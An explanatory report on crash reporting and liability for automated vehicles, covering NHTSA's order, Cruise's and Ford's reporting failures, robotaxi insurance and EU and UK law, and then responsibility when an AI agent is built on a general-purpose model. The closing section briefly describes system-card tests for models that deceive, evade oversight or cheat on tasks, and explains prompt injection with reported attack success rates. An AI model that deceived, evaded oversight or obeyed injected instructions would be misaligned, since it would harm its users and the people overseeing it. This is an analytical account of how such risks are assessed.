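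The outcome depends heavily on the operator's question to the supplier, which NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* did not require. The order requires a company to update its report when it receives new information, but not to look for that information. If the operator hadn't asked, the supplier would have had a log of one more hard stop and no reason to examine the recordings.

The companies' contracts could require the operator to forward every complaint within a day. They could also name one company to file the first report and send the others the report's reference number. NHTSA already encourages a company that files a second report to cite the first. The contracts should require the companies to share the written account of the crash, because NHTSA may leave it out of the published report.

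### How the order changed from 2021 to 2025

NHTSA issued the order on June 29, 2021, and amended it that August, in April 2023 and in April 2025. The August 2021 amendment moved reporting to a new website without changing what companies had to report, according to NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The 2025 amendment made much larger changes:

| | Under the 2023 version | Since June 16, 2025 |
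|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | One day, then an update on the tenth day | Five days |
| Airbag deployment alone | Five days | Five days |
| Towing alone | Five days | Five days, for driving systems only |
| Other crashes with a driving system | All of them, monthly | Monthly, with the limits on minor damage |
| Several companies with notice of one crash | Each reports | One report, unless another company has materially different information |
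| A month with nothing to report | The company must confirm this | No report |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives the agency's reasons. The one-day deadline meant that companies needed staff available on weekends and holidays, even though NHTSA often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly serious crash. Duplicate reports had little value for investigations and sometimes caused confusion when it wasn't clear that they described the same crash.

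### Is the order permanent?

The order is still temporary and lasts three years from its issue in April 2025, unless NHTSA extends or replaces it. According to the law firm Honigman, NHTSA had planned to propose a permanent rule before an earlier version of the order was due to expire in April 2026. In that proposal, NHTSA was to consider covering more kinds of incidents and requiring companies to report how many vehicles they had on the road and how far those vehicles drove.

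As of May 2026, NHTSA was still "planning" that rule, according to its notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The agency considered 14 public comments and kept the existing order unchanged. It said the public might be able to comment on the order's scope if it published a proposed rule.

The notice had the narrower purpose of renewing approval to collect the reports. US agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information from the public, and the office last approved the order's reporting requirement in March 2023, for three years. In March 2026, NHTSA said it would seek to extend a current approval, but in May it asked to reinstate a previous one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. A lapse could matter in a dispute, because people don't have to answer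 a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number. A permanent rule would still need this approval, but the reporting duty would no longer have an end date.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still ran over her, then stopped. Its software didn't detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

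Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the whole event, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The written report Cruise filed that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash.

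Cruise did give NHTSA a copy of the full video that day, before it filed the report, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. But it left out the dragging again in its follow-up report on October 11. It first described the dragging in a required crash report on November 3, a month after the crash.

The video makes it harder to argue that Cruise was trying to hide the dragging permanently. But an agency that receives many reports uses the written accounts to decide which crashes to examine. Cruise's account said the car stopped after hitting a person whom another driver had thrown into its path. It omitted that the car then moved again on its own, which was the best evidence of a software defect.

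The penalties came from several authorities:

| Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles, October 2023 | Withdrew Cruise's permit to operate without drivers |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500, the maximum, at $7,500 for each of 15 days of withheld information |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million, and at least two years of closer supervision |
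| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

In its agreement with prosecutors, Cruise admitted providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors can still pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement. They said they settled partly because the employees Cruise had identified as responsible no longer worked there. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Cruise would in future also send its collision reports to the California commission.

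The fines were small for a company backed by General Motors. NHTSA did not explain how it reached $1.5 million, but 31 days for the first report and 23 for the second, at today's maximum daily rate, would come to almost exactly that. Losing the permit harmed Cruise much more. The company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to Fortune (2024). In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

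Cruise also told NHTSA that it had reviewed its past reports and added missing details to four others, all involving low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The settlement required Cruise to submit a plan for better reporting that would promote descriptions of what the driving system did.

Cruise both developed the driving system and ran the fleet, so it had all the relevant recordings. In a partnership, a second company might notice such an omission. A carmaker that had watched the full video and then read its partner's report would have had materially different information, and would have had to file its own report. But a carmaker that had seen only the report could rely on it, and might never learn that the car had moved again.

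### What Ford did not know

Ford's failure was different, because the company didn't know about the crashes. Its BlueCruise system provides Level 2 driver assistance and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways. In 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing one person in San Antonio on February 24 and two in Philadelphia on March 3.

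The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, when its staff saw a post on an online forum. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month after it happened, when the NTSB contacted the company. Ford then informed NHTSA. The NTSB did not accuse Ford of breaking the order, because the duty to report begins only when a company has notice of a crash.

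The cars sent Ford data, but Ford had not designed its telemetry to detect reportable crashes. One program recorded speed and whether BlueCruise was on. In San Antonio, its data stopped five and a half minutes before the crash, and in Philadelphia it recorded none of the trip. Another program recorded where the driver was looking, and in Philadelphia its last data came 23 seconds before the crash. Ford could not learn from either program whether an airbag had deployed.

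The Philadelphia car also had a feature that calls 911 after a crash, and it worked. One of the car's modules had recorded that BlueCruise was on, but the crash data that reached Ford contained nothing about BlueCruise. Several companies sharing a car could easily have the same problem, with the crash alert going to one and the driving data to another.

Ford relied mostly on people to tell it about crashes. It filed 35 crash reports under the order's Level 2 rules between July 2021 and December 2025. Drivers or their representatives were the source for 16 of these. Ford named telemetry as the source for only two, and the description of one of those shows that the driver had reported the crash.

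After the NTSB published its findings, a Ford spokesperson said the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, according to ArcaMax. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

### What the published numbers can show

NHTSA's database helps identify individual crashes that need a closer look, and NHTSA says Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations. But the database is a poor guide to which company's cars are safer, for four main reasons.

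Companies differ greatly in how many of their crashes they detect. Through December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 Level 2 reports, about 85% of the total, while nine carmakers had each filed fewer than ten. Telemetry was the source for 83% of Tesla's reports. The NTSB thought differences in the systems might explain part of the gap, but not all of it, and concluded that the database probably misses many Level 2 crashes.

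Suppose two carmakers each have 200 reportable crashes a year. One detects 95% of them through telemetry and files 190 reports. The other learns of only 10%, from its customers, and files 20. If the second carmaker installs telemetry as good as the first's, its count will rise from 20 to 190 even though its cars are no more dangerous. A carmaker that cares about its public image therefore has a reason not to improve its telemetry. This problem is smaller for robotaxis, because their operators usually monitor them closely.

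Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far the vehicles drive. If one robotaxi company reports 60 crashes over 30 million miles and another reports 12 over 2 million, the company with fewer reports has three times the crash rate. Anyone calculating crash rates from NHTSA's data would need to get the mileage elsewhere, often from the company itself. Waymo's comparison with human drivers depends on such additional data.

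Some crashes appear more than once in the data because older versions of the order required each company involved to report them, and a company may still file several versions of one report. NHTSA tries to link reports of the same crash, but this can fail if a vehicle identification number is missing or wrong. The rules since June 2025 leave out duplicates and many minor crashes, so counts from before and after that date aren't directly comparable, and a fall in reports that summer would not show that the cars had become safer.

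Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the written account of a crash. The database may then show that a robotaxi and a cyclist collided, but not whether the robotaxi turned across the cyclist's path or was stopped at a red light. Companies have also sometimes classified driver assistance as an automated driving system, or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct this.

### Should companies report less or more?

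Carmakers mainly argue that quick reports are often poor. Companies told NHTSA that the one-day deadline made errors more likely and gave the agency no meaningful benefit. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), whose members make about 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, has commented on the order since its first year. In 2026 it asked for five business days instead of five calendar days, but NHTSA refused because companies can file early and add details later.

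NHTSA accepted other arguments for lighter reporting. It considers minor crashes less likely to reveal defects, and thinks leaving them out lets its staff concentrate on serious ones. In its May 2026 notice, it also declined to collect data on near-misses or mileage, which would add to companies' work. It described the order as an early-warning system not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it can request mileage during an investigation.

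However, reporting is cheap by NHTSA's estimates. The agency expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking two hours, for a total labor cost of about $2.4 million. That is about $250 each, or $22,000 a year for the average company. The carmakers' association and others questioned the estimates, but reporting would be a small expense for a company testing robotaxis even if it cost several times as much. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise also required the company to report its mileage by zip code every 90 days, so a fleet operator can evidently provide such figures.

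Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported keeping the order but argued that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to withhold the details of a crash on a public road. It also argued that a company that can receive data from its cars, or monitor how they perform, should have to identify and report crashes. It cited Ford, which used telemetry to evaluate BlueCruise but not to find crashes.

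NHTSA kept its definition of notice, noting that the definition already covers information from any source. That doesn't answer the criticism, because Ford had no information about the San Antonio crash until somebody posted it online. NHTSA also rejected calls for independent checks of the reports, saying that they would cause delays and that it already consults police reports, news stories and complaints. Those sources might reveal a crash that a company had failed to report, but they would rarely show why the company's software had braked or moved off.

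The relaxed deadline is the least worrying of the 2025 changes. Cruise filed its first report on time but left out the most important fact, and Ford could not have met any deadline for a crash it didn't know about. The one-report rule carries more risk for shared cars, because the only company to report may now be one that knows only part of what happened. NHTSA could reduce that risk with little effort by requiring the reporting company to send its full report, including any confidential account, to the other named companies responsible for the car. Those companies would then have to compare it with what they knew.

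Consumer Reports' proposal on telemetry would close part of the gap that Ford revealed, but a carmaker could escape the duty by building cars that send less data. The NTSB's recommendation would avoid this problem, because NHTSA would require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturer automatically of any crash that meets the order's criteria. The requirement would not cover cars already on the road, so for years NHTSA would still depend on their owners to know that the system had been on and to tell the carmaker.

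## Who pays when an automated car causes harm?

An injured person can usually claim against several of the companies behind an automated car. Which company finally bears the loss depends on their contracts, which they rarely publish, and their insurance. For example, a fleet operator might pay an injured cyclist and recover most of the money from its insurer, and the software supplier might later reimburse the insurer. So it helps to ask separately whom the cyclist can claim against, how the companies' contracts divide the loss, and who insures it.

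### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence claim, the injured person must show that a company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the injury. Under product liability law in most US states, a maker has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. The defect may be a manufacturing fault in one item, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. For design defects, many courts ask whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost.

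Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist at dusk. Each company would face a different claim:

| Company | Most likely claim | What the cyclist would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Component maker | Product liability | The camera was defective, for example because its lens had clouded |
| Software supplier | Product liability or negligence | A feasible change to the software would have avoided the crash |
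| Carmaker | Product liability | The finished car was defective, even if a supplier's part was the cause |
| Fleet operator | Negligence | Staff sent the car out with a dirty sensor, or ignored earlier complaints |

When a manufacturer builds a sound component into a product badly, many US courts hold the component's supplier liable only if it participated substantially in that integration. Mobileye would probably have had a good defense under this rule after the 2016 Florida crash, because Tesla had decided where and how drivers could use Autopilot. The more a supplier helps to design the whole vehicle, the weaker this defense becomes.

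The operator sells rides rather than cars, so courts would not ordinarily hold it strictly liable for a defect. If its depot did everything right and a software error caused the crash, the cyclist may have to bring a product liability case against the supplier or carmaker. That usually requires experts who can examine the software, and few people would spend $300,000 on experts to recover $30,000 for a broken wrist. A company may well settle the claim anyway, but the cyclist has little bargaining power if it refuses.

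State law also determines how much an injured person can collect from each party when several are at fault. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that party must then try to recover the others' shares from them. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, so if one has no money, the injured person loses that share.

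### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

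McGee settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then took Tesla to trial. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. They also said the name "Autopilot" misled people, according to Fortune (2025).

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Parameter, a stock market news site, described the verdict as the first by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash. Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensation. Tesla alone owed the $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

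| | Benavides family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | Shared | Shared | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6 million |

Tesla therefore bore a third of the fault but owed about three quarters of the jury's total award. It had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

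Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported.

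The limit depends on whether the court triples Tesla's own share of the compensation or the full $129 million. Tripling Tesla's share gives a limit of about $128 million, which would cut Tesla's total to roughly $170 million. Tripling the full amount gives a limit of $387 million, which is too high to change the total.

The verdict does not bind other juries, and it concerned driver assistance, with a driver who admitted he had been distracted. The jury assigned McGee 67% of the blame, but a robotaxi would have no driver to share it. Still, the case shows that a warning to the driver may not protect a company that could have built the limit into the car. The NTSB had criticized Tesla for not building in that limit in 2017, more than a year before McGee's crash.

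Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported one such settlement in September.

### Robotaxi cases have ended in settlements

No court appears to have published a judgment dividing the blame for a robotaxi crash among a software supplier, a carmaker and a separate operator. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the Tempe crash, on undisclosed terms. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the pedestrian its car dragged in San Francisco. In both cases, the same company developed the software and ran the cars.

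An earlier case came closer to testing the law. In 2018, a motorcyclist named Oscar Nilsson sued General Motors, Cruise's owner, after a collision with one of its test cars in San Francisco. He claimed that the car itself had driven negligently. General Motors denied this but accepted in its court filing that the car was required to use reasonable care. They settled a few months later, so the court never decided what reasonable care means for software.

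Settling quickly often benefits the injured person, who gets money without years of litigation. It also keeps driving logs and the contracts between the companies out of court, so companies in other partnerships learn little about how a judge would divide a similar loss.

### What the annual reports reveal

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about their main risks. Mobileye's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report, describes claims that the supplier faces from several sources.

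Carmakers have held Mobileye responsible for some or all of the cost of repairing or replacing products under warranty, and Mobileye may also have to take part in recalls. It expects that carmakers may ask suppliers to contribute more to recalls and product liability claims as suppliers become more involved in designing vehicles. Its potential liability may also grow as more carmakers buy from it directly.

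Mobileye's chip supplier, STMicroelectronics, is responsible for manufacturing and testing the chips to Mobileye's specifications. Mobileye remains liable for failures caused by a faulty chip design. Its contracts contain disclaimers and limits on liability, but it warns that these may not stop a product liability claim, especially one from a pedestrian, who never agreed to them.

The contracts are sometimes surprisingly basic. ZF, Valeo and Aptiv, which build Mobileye's products into systems for carmakers, accounted for 62% of its revenue in 2025. Mobileye has no written agreement with any of them beyond standard purchase orders under its general terms and conditions. General terms can limit liability, but they are poorly suited to specifying who must investigate a crash or pass on a particular car's driving data.

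The indemnity agreements Mobileye describes having with customers and business partners cover claims that its products infringe someone else's patents or other intellectual property. For robotaxis, it lists "liability allocation" among the things it and its partners may disagree about, along with access to data and the cost of software updates.

Insurance may not cover the remaining losses. Mobileye warns of broad exclusions and large deductibles (the part of a loss the insured company pays itself). For its more advanced products, including the driving system in the Volkswagen van, it says adequate cover may be "partially or entirely unavailable".

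Mobileye drafted these warnings to protect itself from claims by its shareholders, so they tend to include everything that could go wrong and are weak evidence that large losses are likely. The statement that carmakers have already made Mobileye pay for repairs is stronger evidence, because it describes something that has happened.

Aurora plans to move much of the risk to its customers. For now, it owns most of its driverless trucks and hauls the freight itself, so an injured motorist would naturally claim against Aurora. Under its planned subscription model, partners would own the trucks, run the fleets and buy the insurance, according to Medici List, a site that summarizes company filings. A freight company that owns its trucks will want Aurora to promise to pay if the software causes a crash. Aurora also lists insurance as a risk in its annual report, as Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors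 Dashboard* shows.

Uber has long paid for crashes by drivers it does not employ. According to its annual reports, it uses a mix of outside insurance and self-insurance, partly through an insurer it owns. That experience has given it claims staff and crash data that a start-up lacks. But if Uber owns the Lucid robotaxis, as planned, it could also face claims over their maintenance. A fault in Nuro's software could also cause many similar crashes at once.

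None of this reveals the terms that matter most in a particular partnership. Companies must file some important contracts with the US securities regulator, but they can black out details that they treat as confidential and that are not material to investors. The public does not know how much Nuro would pay Uber after a crash, whether Mobileye's liability to Volkswagen is capped, or who pays for lost rides during a recall.

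### One loss passing through four companies

In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi hits a cyclist, whose losses come to $12 million. The operator's insurance covers $10 million above a $1 million deductible. The software supplier has promised to indemnify the operator for crashes caused by its software, up to $5 million per crash. The supplier has its own insurance, with a $2 million deductible.

The operator settles with the cyclist for the full $12 million. It pays the $1 million deductible and the $1 million above the policy limit, and its insurer pays the other $10 million. The driving logs then show that the software misjudged the cyclist's speed, so the supplier owes $5 million under the indemnity.

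The operator and its insurer both want that money. In many US states, unless the policy provided otherwise, the operator would first recover its uninsured $2 million, and the insurer would get the remaining $3 million. Finally, the supplier claims on its own insurance.

| Who bears the loss, in $ million | Cyclist | Operator | Operator's insurer | Supplier | Supplier's insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
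| After the crash | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the settlement | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| After the indemnity | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| After the supplier's insurer pays | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The supplier made the mistake but bears only a sixth of the loss, which could weaken its incentive to prevent another mistake. If $8 million of extra testing would have avoided the crash, the testing would have been worthwhile for the companies as a group, but it would have saved the supplier only $2 million directly. The supplier might still do the testing to protect its reputation, its permits or its future insurance premiums.

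The result also depends on the evidence. If the logs had shown a dirty sensor, the indemnity would not have applied and the operator's side would have paid the whole $12 million. The supplier usually holds the logs, so an operator that agrees to such an indemnity needs the right to see them or have an independent expert examine them.

The cap would not stop the cyclist from suing the supplier directly. The supplier could then owe the full $12 million, and could recover the $7 million above its cap only if the operator had promised to cover that amount.

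Shared software adds the risk that one fault will cause many similar crashes. If a faulty update caused four crashes of this size and the contract also capped the supplier's payments at $10 million a year, the supplier would pay $10 million of a $48 million loss. The operator's policy might have an annual limit too. Insurers are used to human drivers, whose crashes are largely independent, so premiums from many careful drivers can cover the mistakes of a few. That works less well when every car in the fleet runs the same software.

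### Mercedes-Benz's promise

To make liability simpler for its customers, Mercedes-Benz said it would accept responsibility for crashes that Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, caused while it was driving. The company began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022. In slow motorway traffic, at up to 60 km/h at first, the driver could look away from the road but had to take over when asked. Mercedes later offered the system in Nevada and California.

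News reports sometimes overstated this as a promise to pay for any crash that happened while the system was on. Koopman objected that Mercedes had promised much less, since a manufacturer is already liable for a defective product. The driver still had duties, such as responding to a request to take over. If a crash happened three seconds after that request, Mercedes and the driver could each have blamed the other. German law also still held the car's keeper liable, so an injured pedestrian would have claimed against the keeper's insurer whatever Mercedes had promised.

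The promise still had some value for buyers, because it made it harder for Mercedes to argue that they should have been watching the road. No publicly known crash tested it. The promise was voluntary and depended on Mercedes wanting to keep selling Drive Pilot. After weak demand and high costs, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class it presented in January 2026 and concentrated on a Level 2 system. With Level 2, the driver has to watch the road and is again the natural person to blame.

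### The British rule: the insurer pays first

Britain put a similar promise into law but made the insurer responsible for it. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone injured, without their having to prove negligence or a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the carmaker or software supplier.

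The cyclist in the example would need to deal with only one company. The insurer has the money and experience to argue with a software supplier. The supplier's $5 million cap probably wouldn't apply, because the insurer takes over the cyclist's claim rather than the operator's. The supplier could therefore have to pay much more of the loss.

As an exception, the Act lets the insurer refuse to pay for an owner's own injuries if the owner alters the software without permission or fails to install an update they should know is critical to safety. The insurer generally still has to compensate other people, but may be able to recover the money from the owner. The parties can also dispute whether the vehicle "caused" the accident, for example when it brakes for a shadow and the car behind swerves into a wall.

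The rule has been in force since 2021 but applies only to vehicles the government has recognized as able to drive themselves. The government had recognized none by early December 2026, so insurers have yet to show that they can recover these losses from suppliers. If they can't get the driving data, they may charge all operators more.

### The new EU rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against the companies that developed the car. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, whether it comes with the car or arrives later as an update.

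Under the directive, a person injured by a defective robotaxi can claim against its manufacturer. They can also claim against the maker of a defective component if that component made the vehicle defective and was installed under the manufacturer's control. Volkswagen and Mobileye could therefore each owe the full amount. A contract between them could divide the loss afterwards, but it could not limit what the injured person receives.

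The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the injured person has a plausible claim. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules should help the cyclist with the broken wrist, who could not pay for experts to search the software for an error.

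Manufacturers normally aren't liable for a defect that didn't exist when they sold the product. They lose this defense if the defect comes from an update they control, or from their failure to provide an update needed for safety.

Another defense, which may be more disputed, lets a manufacturer in most EU countries avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A software supplier might use this defense when a neural network fails to recognize one unusual kind of bicycle. It should be hard to prove if ordinary testing could have revealed the problem, but courts will have to decide how much testing counts as ordinary.

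Any liability a fleet operator has merely for running the car comes from national traffic law, not the directive, and the rules differ by country. In Germany, the keeper must pay for injuries without proof of fault, up to €10 million per crash for an automated vehicle. An injured person could claim from the keeper's insurer first, then claim under the directive if the losses exceeded that limit.

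### Waymo and Allianz

Waymo will face these rules when it starts carrying passengers in Munich, which it hopes to do toward the end of 2027 (Waymo, *Servus München*, 2026). In September 2026, it announced a partnership with Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz. The partnership includes fleet insurance, general and product liability insurance, digital claims handling and joint safety research (Browning, *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*, 2026). Waymo also plans to use the arrangement in London.

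Allianz's autonomous vehicle expert, Stefan Sellschopp, argued in *Safety, trust, and liability* that whoever puts the vehicle on the road should be strictly liable. He wants insurance to compensate the victim first and the companies to settle the rest afterwards. This is close to the British rule, and it also suits Allianz, which sells the insurance that such a rule would require.

Waymo is easy to cover with a single insurer for both operator and software liability, because it develops the software and runs the fleet. That insurer has less reason to spend years arguing over whether the operator or the software was at fault in a crash. For the Volkswagen van, the insurer of MOIA's fleet might have to recover money from Mobileye, whose own insurer would want to dispute the cause. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets*, argued that the law resolved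 the question of liability centuries ago. That reasonably describes the victim's claim against the keeper in Germany, but it is less convincing for claims between companies, which Mobileye lists as a possible source of disputes.

Insurers can also act as a check on safety, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Allianz's *The future of safe and sustainable mobility* called for unrestricted access to data about accidents and other safety-critical events. An insurer with that access could raise premiums or refuse cover for freeway driving after incidents like those of 2026. The partners have not published the policy's limits, its price or what data Waymo must share, so it is unclear whether Allianz can do this.

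Waymo already had some evidence to offer an insurer. Its *New Swiss Re study* (2024) presented joint research with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, on liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven cars, according to Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re*. Claims are useful here because people file them when they think Waymo should pay for a crash.

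The injury figure rested on only two claims, compared with the 26 expected at the average rate for all human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true reduction against that average could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. Injury claims can also take years to settle, so the number of claims is a poor guide to their eventual cost. Allianz expects automation to reduce the number of claims but make each one more expensive, because the vehicles are more complex. An insurer could therefore set the wrong premium if it knew only how often Waymo's cars crashed.

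### Should software owe the same care as a human driver?

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman want to make claims simpler without new insurance rules. They propose that the law treat the driving system as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If it drove in a way that would be negligent for a human, its manufacturer would have to pay.

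The cyclist would then need to prove only that the robotaxi drove carelessly, for example by running a red light, and a video might be enough to prove it. The cyclist would not have to find the faulty line of code or show that a safer design was feasible. The rule would also have suited the Cruise crash in San Francisco, since a careful human driver who had just hit somebody would not drive on without checking where the person was.

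Widen and Koopman propose a separate rule for cars that share the driving with a person. When the system asks the driver to take over, the driver should have at least ten seconds before the law can blame them for what happens. A driver who ignored the request for longer could still be responsible. This rule would have answered the question that Mercedes's promise left open. It would also discourage companies from designing systems that hand back control just before a crash.

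Under this rule, a safer fleet would have lower costs, which answers the objection that it would be punished for its few unusual mistakes and get no credit for the crashes it avoids. Suppose human drivers would negligently cause 500 injury crashes over a certain distance, and a robotaxi fleet would cause 100. At an average of $50,000 per crash, the robotaxi company would pay $5 million, while the human drivers' insurers would have paid $25 million. The company would have a real complaint only if juries awarded much more for a computer's mistake than for the same mistake by a person. The punitive damages against Tesla suggest that this could happen, although the jury awarded them for Tesla's own decisions about Autopilot.

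Another objection is that a human driver is the wrong comparison. A robotaxi might hit a car in fog that its radar could detect but no person could see, and still have driven as well as a careful human. Widen and Koopman would still allow product liability claims in such cases. The cyclist would then face the same problem of proof as before, but only when the robotaxi's driving would have been acceptable from a person.

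Two other scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, proposed in 2019 that manufacturers of highly automated vehicles should eventually pay for all injuries arising from the vehicles' operation, regardless of fault. No one would then have to argue about what a careful driver would have done. But manufacturers would also pay for some crashes they could not reasonably have prevented, and would pass the cost on to passengers through higher fares.

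The duty-of-care proposal is harder to apply when several companies build the car. If a robotaxi runs a red light because the carmaker's brakes responded late, the cyclist would still have a simple claim against the manufacturer of the computer driver, but that manufacturer could be Volkswagen, Mobileye or both. A legislature could solve this by naming the company that already answers to the regulator for the vehicle, as the British authorization system would allow. It would also have to require that company to carry enough insurance. California makes companies show that they can pay $5 million before they test or deploy self-driving cars, but that amount would cover less than half of the cyclist's $12 million loss.

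## How is responsibility divided today when a general-purpose model runs inside an agent?

As of December 2026, the companies that build and use an AI agent bear most of the responsibility for what it does. The developer of the underlying model tests it, mainly for severe dangers, and publishes results. But the developer's standard contract promises little about how well the model will work and leaves most losses with the customer. The incident reporting laws in force mainly cover very serious harm, and the European Union has postponed until December 2027 its rules for sensitive uses such as hiring.

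In a hypothetical example, Company A trains a general-purpose model. Company B turns it into a hiring agent that reads applications, looks up applicants online and sends rejections. Company C, a retailer, uses the agent to fill jobs. Company A then releases a new version of its model, which treats career gaps as a stronger sign of unreliability. The agent starts rejecting more people who have taken parental leave, most of them women.

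### What each company knows

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single company in such a chain has all the relevant information. The developer understands the model's limitations and known ways of failing, but not how customers will use it. The builder adapts the model to a particular kind of work, often with less technical skill than the developer. The user knows the work best, but may never hear about problems the other two have found.

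The paper gives three reasons why a risk may stay hidden from the user: another company may keep it confidential, another company may not have noticed it, or it may come from how the parts interact and so appear only when somebody uses the agent. The hiring agent is an example of the third. A's model may be better on average after the update, and B's instructions to "prefer reliable candidates" were harmless with the old version.

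Regulators mostly hold the user responsible anyway. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defense because an organization that chooses to use such a system is responsible for the results. C could expect a similar response if it blamed the agent.

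Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the user but extend regulation to the user's suppliers. Microsoft, which sells cloud services and AI agents, helped fund the research, though this conclusion would add to the duties of companies like it.

The argument is stronger for some failures than for others. C couldn't have known how A's new version weighs career gaps. But C and B decided to let the agent send rejections without a person reading them, and they could have decided otherwise without knowing anything about the model. The paper accepts this point and says that companies should limit what an agent can do by technical means, because reviewing its decisions afterwards is insufficient.

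### What a system card covers

The main public evidence about a model is its system card, a long report that large developers publish with each major release. System cards typically cover whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, whether it deceives people or evades oversight, and whether it cheats on tasks. Many also include tests of bias and of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads.

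These results are useful to a builder, but they depend heavily on the test conditions. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that strong prompt injection attacks succeeded about one time in 20 on the first attempt, and about a third of the time when attackers had ten attempts. Newer models will have different rates, but the builder still decides how many attempts an attacker gets. B's agent reads thousands of applications written by strangers, so it is much more exposed than an agent that reads only a company's own files.

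A system card contains less information about limits of use. Developers mostly put those in their usage policies and technical documentation, where they tend to forbid harmful purposes rather than specify where the model is reliable. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to publish each new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A could comply by writing that its model is for general business tasks, but B would learn nothing about career gaps from that.

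B therefore has to test the whole agent. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) lists what goes into even a simple program that summarizes meetings: the model and its training data, any further training, the sources it looks up, the standing instructions and the surrounding software. A change to any of these can alter the result. B could test the hiring agent by running the same invented applications, with and without a career gap, before and after every change and comparing the rejection rates.

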